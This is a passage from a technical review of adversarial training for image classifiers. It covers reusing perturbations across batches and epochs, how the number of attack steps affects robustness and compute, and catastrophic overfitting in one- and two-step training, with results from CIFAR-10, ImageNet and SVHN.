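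Restarts might also matter when training is short. Mądry and colleagues' explanation depends on using each image many times, and training on web-scale data may use each one only once or twice. However, such training also uses far more images, which may provide the same variety.

No published experiment appears to vary the number of restarts during training while holding everything else fixed. The closest is *Batch-in-Batch* (2024), which gives each image several starting points, spaced farther apart than independent random draws would be. Attacks from these points produced more varied losses, and models trained this way were less sensitive to where a one-step attack began. However, the paper mainly studies one-step attacks, where the starting point matters most, and it changes both the number of starting points and how they are chosen. For training with multi-step attacks over many epochs,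 one attack run from a random starting point remains the sensible default.

### Keeping the change from one batch to the next

Ordinary PGD training discards δ after every weight update. "Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, keeps it and also uses each gradient pass twice. It begins with δ = 0 and then processes each batch as follows:

1. Run one forward and backward pass on the images with the current δ added. This gives a gradient for the weights and another for δ.
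2. Update the weights with the first gradient.
3. Move δ by the full budget ε along the sign of the second gradient, and clip it to the box.
4. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, then go on to the next batch without resetting δ.

Each weight update takes only one gradient pass. Because every batch appears m times in a row, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. *SORA* (2026) uses eight repeats and 10 epochs for its comparison with this method, so each image contributes to 80 weight updates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also uses free training for its robust models.

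When the next batch arrives, each image starts with a change that the attack made for an unrelated image. *SORA* links this to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many different images. Wong and colleagues doubted that a leftover change was a particularly good starting point and tested it in one-step training. Starting from the previous batch's change gave 42.37% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 44.01% from random starting points. Free training probably benefits more from taking repeated steps on one batch than from carrying the change over to the next.

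Free training is fast but not always as effective as PGD training. Using the same techniques to speed up both methods, Wong and colleagues reached 46.18% robust accuracy and 78.38% clean accuracy in 21 minutes with free training, compared with 50.69% and 82.46% in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD.

### Keeping a change for each image across epochs

A leftover perturbation should be more useful if it is reused on the image it came from. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that does this, ATTA, in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They first tested whether perturbations stay effective as the model trains, and found that those made against the models from the three preceding epochs kept more than 93% of their effect on the current model, by both error rate and loss. Perturbations made against separately trained copies of the model transferred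 less well.

The attack can therefore spread its steps over several epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step attack.

Data augmentation makes it harder to reuse a perturbation from one epoch in the next. CIFAR-10 training usually adds a 4-pixel border to each image, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and flips the result half the time. There are 81 possible windows and two orientations, so the chance that an image gets the same window and orientation in two successive epochs is 1 in 162. A perturbation fitted to one version will usually be misaligned with the next.

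ATTA handles this by storing the change in the coordinates of the bordered image. In each epoch, it does the following:

1. Apply the same random crop and flip to the clean image and its stored altered version, and record which ones were used.
2. Run K attack steps from the altered version, staying within ε of the clean image.
3. Update the weights on the result.
4. Reverse the flip and crop, and save the new change in its original position.

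On CIFAR-10, ATTA replaces the stored perturbations with slight noise every ten epochs, because perturbations made against a much earlier version of the model may no longer be useful. The border around each image increases the storage from 614 MB to 960 MB.

Realigning the changes is essential. With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 50.96% robust accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues reused the changes without realigning them, robust accuracy fell to 42.55% and clean accuracy rose from 85.71% to 91.65%, as expected from a weaker attack. Removing augmentation gave 41.64% robust accuracy and 82.53% clean accuracy.

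The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a wide residual network, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy, standard training | Minutes | Robust accuracy, TRADES | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.07% | 2,027 | 56.6% | 2,028 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 50.96% | 134 | 54.50% | 199 |
| ATTA, 3 steps | 52.56% | 267 | 56.36% | 320 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 54.33% | 690 | 57.34% | 752 |

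These figures overstate the benefit of carrying changes over. Ten-step ATTA needs as many gradient passes per update as ten-step PGD, yet it finished in about a third of the time. The saving must come from something else, such as a shorter training schedule, which can also affect robustness. The PGD result in standard training also looks low, since Wong and colleagues got 50.69% with seven steps under a stronger evaluation attack.

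The TRADES columns give a more believable estimate because the PGD result there is stronger. Three steps from stored perturbations came within 0.3 points of ten steps from a fresh start, and ten steps from stored perturbations gained only 0.7 points over the same baseline. ATTA therefore seems better at saving steps than at producing a more robust model. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, two-step ATTA had 43.51% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 43.40% reported for free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

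### Starting from the history of earlier attacks

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, improved one-step training by starting attacks from perturbations stored from earlier ones. They noticed that two-step PGD avoided catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, in a setting where one-step training did not. Two-step PGD amounts to one step from a start that is already adversarial, and taking that start from an earlier attack avoids the extra gradient pass.

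They compared starts from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, and from a running history of the image's gradients. The last of these stores a starting change η and a history g for each image, and updates them once per epoch:

$$s = \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad g \leftarrow \mu g + s$$

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}(\eta + \alpha s), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g)\big)$$

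The model trains on δ, which follows only the latest gradient. The next epoch's starting point follows the accumulated gradients, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. A single unusual gradient is therefore less likely to reverse the direction in which the starting point moves.

| Source of the start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
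| Previous batch | 83.15% | 53.20% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch | 82.75% | 53.27% | 47.94% |
| History over all epochs | 81.72% | 54.17% | 49.00% |

These results are for the best checkpoint of each CIFAR-10 run, and all three runs took 73 minutes. Reusing the change on its own image gained less than half a point over reusing it on an unrelated image. Using the full history gained about another point under both attacks but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Jia and colleagues also propose a penalty that keeps the model's outputs similar at the stored start and at the new change, so their method's overall robustness doesn't come from the start alone.

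Storage limits every method that saves a perturbation for each image. A full set would take about 770 GB for ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 resolution, and about 1.2 TB for 100 million generated CIFAR-10-sized images. The history method needs two such sets. If training uses each image only once, there is no earlier perturbation to start from.

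## Choosing the number of steps

The step count K largely determines how much compute adversarial training takes. Published sweeps broadly agree that most of the gain in robustness comes within the first eight or ten steps. Further steps add between almost nothing and about two and a half points of robust accuracy, and clean accuracy tends to fall as K rises.

### A sweep on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with 5, 10, 20 and 30 attack steps. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Training used only attacked images and lasted 110 epochs. The main evaluation attack took 2,000 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

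| Steps K | Step size (levels) | Total travel (levels) | Gradient passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step attack | Robust accuracy, 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 11 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 62.5% | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Going from 5 steps to 30 gains 3.3 points of robust accuracy but takes 31 gradient passes per update instead of 6, about 5.2 times as many. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-152 for 110 epochs with a 30-step attack, which took 36 hours on 128 TPU v3 cores. Judging by the number of gradient passes, training with 5 steps would have taken about 7 hours.

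The longer attack also lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points. If a share p of the images are attacked, the 30-step model classifies more images correctly overall than the 5-step model only when 3.3p > 4.7(1 − p), or p is above about 59%. If attacks are rare, training with 5 steps therefore gives better average accuracy. A developer who cares mainly about the worst case would give more weight to accuracy on attacked images.

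Part of the robustness gain may not come from the number of steps. Xie and Yuille used larger steps for the two shortest attacks and apparently kept their default of 1 level for the other two. The first three attacks therefore travel 20 levels, and the last travels 30. If the gradient sign stays constant, 30% of coordinates stop short of the edge in the first three settings and 5% in the last.

The attacks with 5, 10 and 20 steps can all travel the same total distance, so the 2.3-point gain across them is good evidence that more gradient computations help. The final 1-point gain, from 20 to 30 steps, could come from either the extra steps or the extra travel. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step experiment, a shortfall in travel affecting half the coordinates led to a loss of 3 points, so a smaller shortfall could plausibly account for 1 point. A five-step attack with steps of 6.4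 levels could have crossed the whole box, and might have narrowed the gap to the longer attacks without any extra computation.

The choice of evaluation attack matters as much as the travel. Under a ten-step evaluation, the first three models are within half a point of each other and the 30-step model looks worst, so extra training steps appear to do harm.

The 2,000-step attack is targeted, and pushing an image into one particular class out of 1,000 is much harder than pushing it into any wrong class. When Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on a published ResNet-152 trained with 30 attack steps and the same budget, the model classified only 6.3% of images correctly. The sweep doesn't show how much K matters against untargeted attacks. It also applies only when every training image is attacked, since training with five steps left almost no robustness when clean images were mixed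 into the batches.

### Sweeps on CIFAR-10

Two teams varied K on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a 28-layer wide ResNet, and the usual budget of 8 levels. Gowal and colleagues trained it with and without 500,000 extra unlabelled images, and evaluated it with AutoAttack's main components and MultiTargeted, an attack that tries every wrong class in turn. Qin and colleagues used only MultiTargeted for evaluation. The travel and clean accuracy in the table come from Gowal and colleagues' runs, and the clean accuracy is for training without the extra images.

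| Steps K | Gradient passes | Total travel (levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust, Gowal and colleagues | Robust with additional images, Gowal and colleagues | Robust, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 9 | 14.3 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% | 46.03% |
| 10 | 11 | 17.9 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% | not tested |
| 16 | 17 | 28.6 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% | 46.14% |

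Gowal and colleagues found the largest gain between four and eight steps, 2.1 points without the additional images and 2.4 with them. But here too, the total distance the attack can travel changes with the number of steps. They set the step size to 1.25ε/K, with a minimum of about 1.8 levels, so four steps cover only 10 levels and leave 37.5% of coordinates short of the ε bound. Eight steps leave 11% short, and ten or sixteen leave none.

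Their two-step model is a partial check, because its attack steps also add up to 10 levels. It reached 47.75%, and using four steps with the same total added only 0.16 points, although the gain was 1.6 points with the additional images. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found only a one-point difference between two steps of 8 levels (16 in total) and seven steps of 2 (14 in total). Some of the apparent benefit of more steps probably comes from reaching the edge of the box.

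Between 10 and 16 steps, travel is no longer a limit. The remaining gain is about half a point, for 55% more gradient passes.

Qin and colleagues found that extra steps helped even less. Increasing the steps from 4 to 16 raised robust accuracy by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. Differences in step size or training schedule may explain why the two teams' results differ so much.

Gowal and colleagues report in a footnote that training with fewer than seven steps often produces masked gradients unless special care is taken, and that using more than ten brought no significant improvement. Their sweep supports the claim about ten steps, if half a point doesn't count as significant. The seven-step minimum looks too strict. Qin and colleagues, cited in the same footnote, found that models trained with one or two steps failed completely, but that a four-step model kept 45.91% robust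 accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' own four-step model also held up under strong attacks. Seven steps is therefore a cautious minimum, since the breakdown in these sweeps occurred below four.

In a more recent sweep of 5 to 40 steps, *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The method trains on clean images for 40 epochs, then does 60 epochs of adversarial training with a loss that gives extra weight to the classes the model handles badly. The paper reports no time for 20 steps, so the table gives an interpolated value.

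| Steps K | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% | 54 |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% | 85 |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% | about 147 |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% | 208 |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% | 270 |

The 11-point jump between five and ten steps is far larger than any in the other sweeps, probably because of the step size. The stated default is 2 levels, but the ten-step row is identical to the 1-level row in a separate comparison of step sizes. If the whole sweep used steps of 1 level, the five-step attack could change a pixel value by about 5 levels at most, and the model never trained on the larger changes used to test it. Its high clean accuracy fits that explanation. With ten steps, step sizes of 1 and 2 levels can both reach the edge of the allowed range from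 this method's nearly clean start, and they gave almost the same AutoAttack accuracy (31.17% and 31.05%).

Beyond ten steps, the results rise and fall without a clear pattern. The paper's main comparison reports 30.57% for ten steps of 2 levels each, half a point below the figure for the same settings in the step-size comparison. Differences of that size are evidently noise, and the one-point drop from 30 to 40 steps may be too. The two-point gain from 10 to 30 steps is more likely to be real, but a single run per setting can't establish that. Wang and colleagues recommend ten steps as a compromise.

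Their timings show that counting gradient passes slightly overestimates how much extra steps slow training. Each step adds about 6.2 seconds to an epoch, on top of a fixed 23 seconds or so. Thirty steps take 2.4 times as long as ten, while counting passes would give 2.8 times.

### Why the gains shrink

Extra steps help training only if they find a higher loss than the shorter attack, and on a model that is already fairly robust, the increase soon becomes small. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* tested Mądry and colleagues' model, which was trained with seven steps, and reports 51.2% accuracy under a seven-step attack, 47.6% under 20 steps and 47.2% under 100. *A2* (2022) reports the same pattern for published robust models, where going from 20 to 100 steps strengthened the attack less than going from 10 to 20. A CIFAR-10 model in *MemLoss* (2025) had 52.10% accuracy under both 500 and 1,000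 steps.

Qin and colleagues' work suggests why so few steps are enough. They measured how far the loss L departs from a straight slope anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\, L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \,\big|$$

A small γ means the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss well throughout the box. γ was around 10 for models trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for models trained with four or more.

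This limits what a longer attack can gain. Write g for the gradient at the clean image and ‖g‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of its entries. On a perfectly straight slope, the highest loss in the box would be L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, and one FGSM step from the clean image would reach it. With curvature, the true maximum can be at most γ above that value, and the FGSM point at most γ below it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;-\; L\big(x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\big) \;\le\; 2\gamma$$

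When γ is 0.1, even a single step reaches a loss within 0.2 of the maximum in the box. For comparison, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. When γ is 10, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the attack may end far below the maximum.

Training with enough steps straightens the loss around each image, which makes a short attack nearly as good as a long one. But γ is only a typical value, so the loss can curve much more around individual images, and the small gains from extra steps presumably come from those images.

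By the same reasoning, larger budgets probably need more steps. If the curvature stays roughly constant across the box, the departure from a straight slope grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the budget from 8 levels to 16 roughly quadruples γ. The gains were larger in Xie and Yuille's sweep, where the budget was 16, than in Qin and colleagues', where it was 8. This would fit the prediction, but the datasets and networks also differ, so the comparison isn't strong evidence.

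### Comparing the gains with chance and with other settings

Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different models. Gowal and colleagues trained their ten-step baseline ten times, and robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points without the additional images and ±0.25 with them. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points over five runs of two TRADES recipes. Clean accuracy can vary much more, by ±1.20 points in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, so the small differences in their clean accuracy column mean little.

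If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.33, so chance will quite often produce a gap of half a point. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is about that size, but it is probably real because it appeared both with and without the additional images. A trainer would need about four runs per setting to detect a true gain of half a point with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points, such as Qin and colleagues saw between 8 and 16 steps, would take more than 80 runs per setting.

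Several other changes gain more than extra steps do, and some cost almost nothing:

- **Weight decay.** This setting shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 on a wide ResNet, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.43% to 52.19%.
- **Weight averaging.** Keeping a running average of the weights during training lifted Gowal and colleagues' ten-step model from 50.80% to as much as 52.31%, a point higher than 16 steps without averaging.
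- **Batch normalization.** These layers rescale a network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch in training, and stored averages in testing. Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training. Their ten-step model then reached 39.2%, the same as the 30-step model without the switch, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher.
- **Depth.** With that switch in place and 30 steps throughout, going from 152 layers to 338 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 44.6% and clean accuracy from 62.1% to 65.4%. Depth isn't free, but unlike extra attack steps it improved both.

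It therefore makes sense to tune the settings that add no compute before increasing the number of steps. This order also makes the step-count comparison more informative, since a badly tuned baseline can hide a difference of a point or two.

### Measuring the gap on one's own model

Published sweeps cover few combinations of data, budget and network. A trainer can estimate whether a longer attack is worth trying by comparing the loss that the training attack reaches with the loss that a much longer attack reaches on the same model:

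1. **Freeze a model** from late in a training run, and take about 1,000 training images. Keep batch normalization in its testing mode for every attack, so that only the attacks differ.
2. **Run the training attack with several step counts**, for example 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30. Reset the step size each time to keep the total travel at about 2.5ε, and use the same random starts.
3. **Run a reference attack** of five runs with 100 steps each. For each image, keep the highest loss found by any attack, including the short ones.
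4. **Compare the results** for each K. Record the average loss, its distance from the reference, and the share of images that only the reference attack fools.

At least one of the reference runs should use Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD often levels off while Auto-PGD is still improving, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that the attack has reached the maximum. But Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by RobustBench's full set of attacks.

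The whole test takes 587 gradient passes per image, or 587,000 for 1,000 images. A 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run with ten attack steps takes 110 million passes, so the test adds about half a percent to that total.

The following figures are invented to show how to read the results. The average loss on the clean images is 0.60.

| Attack | Average loss | Gap to the reference | Share of the rise in loss found | Robust accuracy |
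|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.40 | 0.10 | 89% | 55.0% |
| 10 steps | 1.46 | 0.04 | 96% | 53.4% |
| 20 steps | 1.49 | 0.01 | 99% | 52.8% |
| Reference | 1.50 | 0 | 100% | 52.5% |

Ten steps would be a reasonable choice here. Training with ten steps already covers 1.46 of the 1.50 that the reference attack can find. A longer attack could expose only another 0.04, and would not reduce the 1.46 that remains despite training on it. Going from five steps to ten fools the model on another 1.6% of images and adds five gradient passes per update. Going from ten to 20 would fool it on a further 0.6% and nearly double the computation needed for training.

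One workable rule is to use the smallest number of steps, K, for which an attack with 2K steps fools the model on less than a further 1% of images. The 1% threshold is a judgement, since no published experiment links the number of extra images fooled to the robustness gained by training with more steps. A developer with enough compute should confirm the choice by training with both K and 2K steps, ideally several times each.

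The average loss can be misleading on its own, because a few badly misclassified images may account for much of it. Durgule found that adversarially trained models with very different robustness had similar average loss curves during an attack, but differed much more clearly in the step at which each image was first misclassified. Recording that step during the reference attack takes no extra gradient passes, but the shorter attacks still have to be run because they take larger steps.

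The gap also depends on the attack used in training. A model trained with five steps may have learned to mislead five-step attacks specifically, so its gap can be large even when a model trained with ten steps would have a small one. The trainer should therefore measure the gap on a model trained with the K under consideration, and repeat the measurement as training continues.

A small gap shows only that more steps with the same loss would find few additional adversarial examples, not that the model's measured robustness is correct. When Qin and colleagues replaced an untargeted attack with one that targeted every wrong class, the accuracy of an adversarially trained model fell from 55.26% to 49.79%. Such a weakness can stay hidden however many steps the training attack takes.

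## Training with only one or two attack steps

Training with one or two attack steps takes far less compute than training with the usual ten, but the results appear erratic. Qin and colleagues' two-step model failed, while Gowal and colleagues' two-step model was robust. A small change to the step size, the starting point or the length of training can decide whether a short attack produces a robust model.

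### One-step training on CIFAR-10

For several years most researchers thought one-step training didn't work, because models trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting the step from a uniform random point in the box and clipping the result to the budget. They trained a small residual network for 30 epochs with a budget of 8 levels and tested it against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The figures are averages over three runs. The column for coordinates that stop short assumes a constant gradient sign.

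| Start | Step size (levels) | Coordinates that stop short | Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 0% | Full | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image | 8 | 0% | Stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8 | 50% | Full | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 37.5% | Full | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 0% | Full | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16 | 0% | Stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |

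Unlike in multi-step training, the two settings that bring every coordinate to the edge of the box are the ones that fail. Wong and colleagues also tried step sizes from 1 to 16 levels. Robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10 levels but was zero above 11, so the best step size is very close to those at which training fails.

Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a random start in 2017, with a smaller random change and a step of half the budget. When Wong and colleagues tested that version on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others collapsed. A uniform start over the whole box and a full-sized step raised the average to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

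Wong and colleagues used exact verification on two small MNIST networks to rule out the possibility that the new models resist PGD while remaining vulnerable to other permitted changes. This method proves for each image whether any permitted change fools the model. At a budget of 0.1, it proved that no such change exists for 96.8% of images with one-step training and 96.7% with 40-step PGD training. The method is too slow for larger networks or for the full MNIST budget of 0.3.

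### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. During training with a weak attack, the model suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks, while its accuracy under the weak attack rises. It loses robustness on the training images as well as the test images, so it has overfit to the attack rather than to the training images. Robust overfitting differs because robustness declines gradually, and only on test images.

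Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10, using FGSM with a step of 8 levels from the clean image. For about the first 22 epochs, the loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as the multi-step one. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The shape of the loss around an image explains how both can be true. Before the collapse, the loss rises steadily along the FGSM direction, so the full step raises it most. Afterwards, a shorter step raises it more. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, scaled down the FGSM change and found that the collapsed model was least accurate at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6 levels. The model has learned to classify the clean image and the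 image 8 levels away, but not the ones in between. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, since the model is robust only at particular sizes of change.

Training doesn't repair the damage because it never uses inputs from the region where the model is wrong. Each update lowers the loss at the full-step point, where the loss is already low, so the model is in effect training on harmless images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measured how little the training loss changes as robustness is lost. It evaluated models along the straight line from a running average of the model's weights over recent updates, which was still robust, to the collapsed model itself. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

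The collapse is also fast. Pan saved the model at frequent intervals and found that the steep fall took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images that the model had classified with the smallest margin tended to lose robustness first.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a collapsed model as having almost completely forgotten the features it used for more than one class. This description doesn't explain what triggers the forgetting.

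### Two explanations of the random start

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the perturbations used in training more diverse. FGSM from the clean image changes every coordinate by exactly +8 or −8 levels, except in the rare cases where the gradient is zero, so the model may learn to resist only those values. A random start followed by a step of 8 or 10 levels also produces changes between −8 and +8. With a step of 16 levels, every change is again +8 or −8, and the failure returns.

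Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps FGSM by reducing the perturbation's Euclidean length. The perturbation is shorter because some coordinates stop short of the edge of the allowed range. FGSM works better with shorter perturbations because the loss is closer to linear over them.

The average length is easy to calculate if the gradient's sign doesn't depend on where a coordinate starts. Suppose the sign is positive. The coordinate starts at u, uniform between −ε and ε, and moves up by α. With probability α/(2ε), it reaches the face and contributes ε² to the squared length. Otherwise it ends somewhere between α − ε and ε, with every point equally likely. Adding the two cases gives the mean squared change per coordinate:

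$$\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2} + \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} t^2\,dt \;=\; -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}$$

For d coordinates, the expected length of the whole change is at most √d times the square root of this expression. The bound is nearly exact for images, which have thousands of coordinates. With α = 1.25ε, the three terms are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε². They add up to 0.789ε², whose square root is 0.888ε, or about 7.1 levels per coordinate when the budget is 8.

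| Step size from a random start | Coordinates that reach the face | Typical change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels (ε) | 50% | 6.5 levels |
| 10 levels (1.25ε) | 62.5% | 7.1 levels |
| 12 levels (1.5ε) | 75% | 7.6 levels |
| 16 levels (2ε) | 100% | 8.0 levels |

Wong and colleagues' step-size curve fits this explanation, since training succeeded at 7.1 levels and failed at 7.6.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested both ideas. To test diversity, they trained with ten-step PGD but moved each finished change to a corner of the box, so that every value in it was either −8 or +8. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. To test length, they took one FGSM step of 7 levels from the clean image, with no randomness. This gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start with a step of 10 levels and 36.35% for FGSM with a step of 8.

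The first result is strong evidence against the diversity explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli provide more evidence with a one-step attack that started from random corners and could produce only four values per coordinate. Training with this attack gave 42.72% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, nearly the same as the 42.69% from a uniform start.

The evidence that shorter steps help is weaker, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped those runs before any collapse. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, taking shorter steps from the clean image helped only up to a point.

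| FGSM step from the clean image (levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.22% | 29.64% |
| 4 | 89.67% | 35.16% |
| 5 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
| 6 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 7 | 90.27% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 89.78% | 0.00% |

Training with a fixed step of 6 levels led to collapse. Training on the same schedule with a random start and a step of 8 levels did not, even though this attack's typical change is longer, at 6.5 levels, so the length of the change can't fully explain the collapse.

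The direction of the change also seems to matter. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli made changes from a random start with a step of 6 levels, then stretched them to the same length as the FGSM change. Training didn't collapse, and robust accuracy ended at 36.4%. The stretched changes point less closely along the gradient's sign, which may be why they are harder for the model to exploit. They also somewhat exceed the budget in many coordinates, so the comparison with FGSM isn't fully controlled.

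Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tried taking the gradient at one random point and starting the step from another. The perturbations were about as diverse as before, but the collapse came earlier when the two points were farther apart. A random start therefore seems to work partly because the attack measures the gradient at the point where the step begins. None of these experiments fully explains the collapse, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that its cause was still unknown.

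### Gradient alignment

To see when FGSM's single gradient is a reliable guide, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient's direction changes between the clean image and a random point η in the box:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places, while a value near 0 means that the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so one is of little use for predicting the other. Unlike Qin and colleagues' γ, gradient alignment depends only on direction.

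In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, while the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations widened. High alignment at the start of training explains why FGSM works at first. A residual network with random initial weights had an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a very wide network with one convolutional layer, it can't be below 0.5.

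They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters, using a budget of 10 levels. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur in a shallow network, although the researchers couldn't trace it to particular filters in deep networks.

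Low alignment could be a symptom of the collapse rather than a cause. The best evidence for a causal role is that penalizing misaligned gradients prevents the collapse, as described below.

When gradients are misaligned, a two-step attack can correct its direction only once. This suggests that two-step training should work at larger perturbation budgets than one-step training but eventually fail in the same way.

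### Budgets at which short attacks fail

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM from the clean image worked up to a budget of 6 levels in 30 epochs of training. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, it worked up to 9 levels, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10 levels. The next table gives their results at larger budgets and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. They averaged five runs per setting and stopped none early. GradAlign is the penalty on misaligned gradients.

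| Data and budget (levels) | One step, random start | One step + GradAlign | Two steps | Two steps + GradAlign | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 45.10% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 47.76% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 29.80% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8 | 0.00% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 47.02% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 31.26% | 38.32% |

With two steps at the larger budgets, results differ sharply between runs, which the averages don't show. At 16 levels on CIFAR-10, the mean is 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs must have collapsed while others kept a good part of their robustness. Someone who trained with only one seed could easily get a working model and conclude that the setting was safe.

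At a budget of 8 levels, two steps seem to be a good compromise between robustness and computation. On CIFAR-10, they gain 3.3 points over one step with one extra gradient pass, and they come within 1.6 points of ten steps with three passes instead of eleven. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why their two-step models succeeded where Qin and colleagues' had failed. They lowered the learning rate to zero over a short run, which may have ended training before a collapse could begin, and they used sign steps for the attack, whereas Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimizer.

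The same caution applies to one-step training, where the safe ratio of step size to budget varies with both the budget and the schedule. Wong and colleagues recommended a step of 10 levels, which worked over 30 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell. Over 200 epochs with a different schedule, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a collapse whenever the step exceeded 8 levels. At a budget of 16 levels, the limit was also 8, or half the budget.

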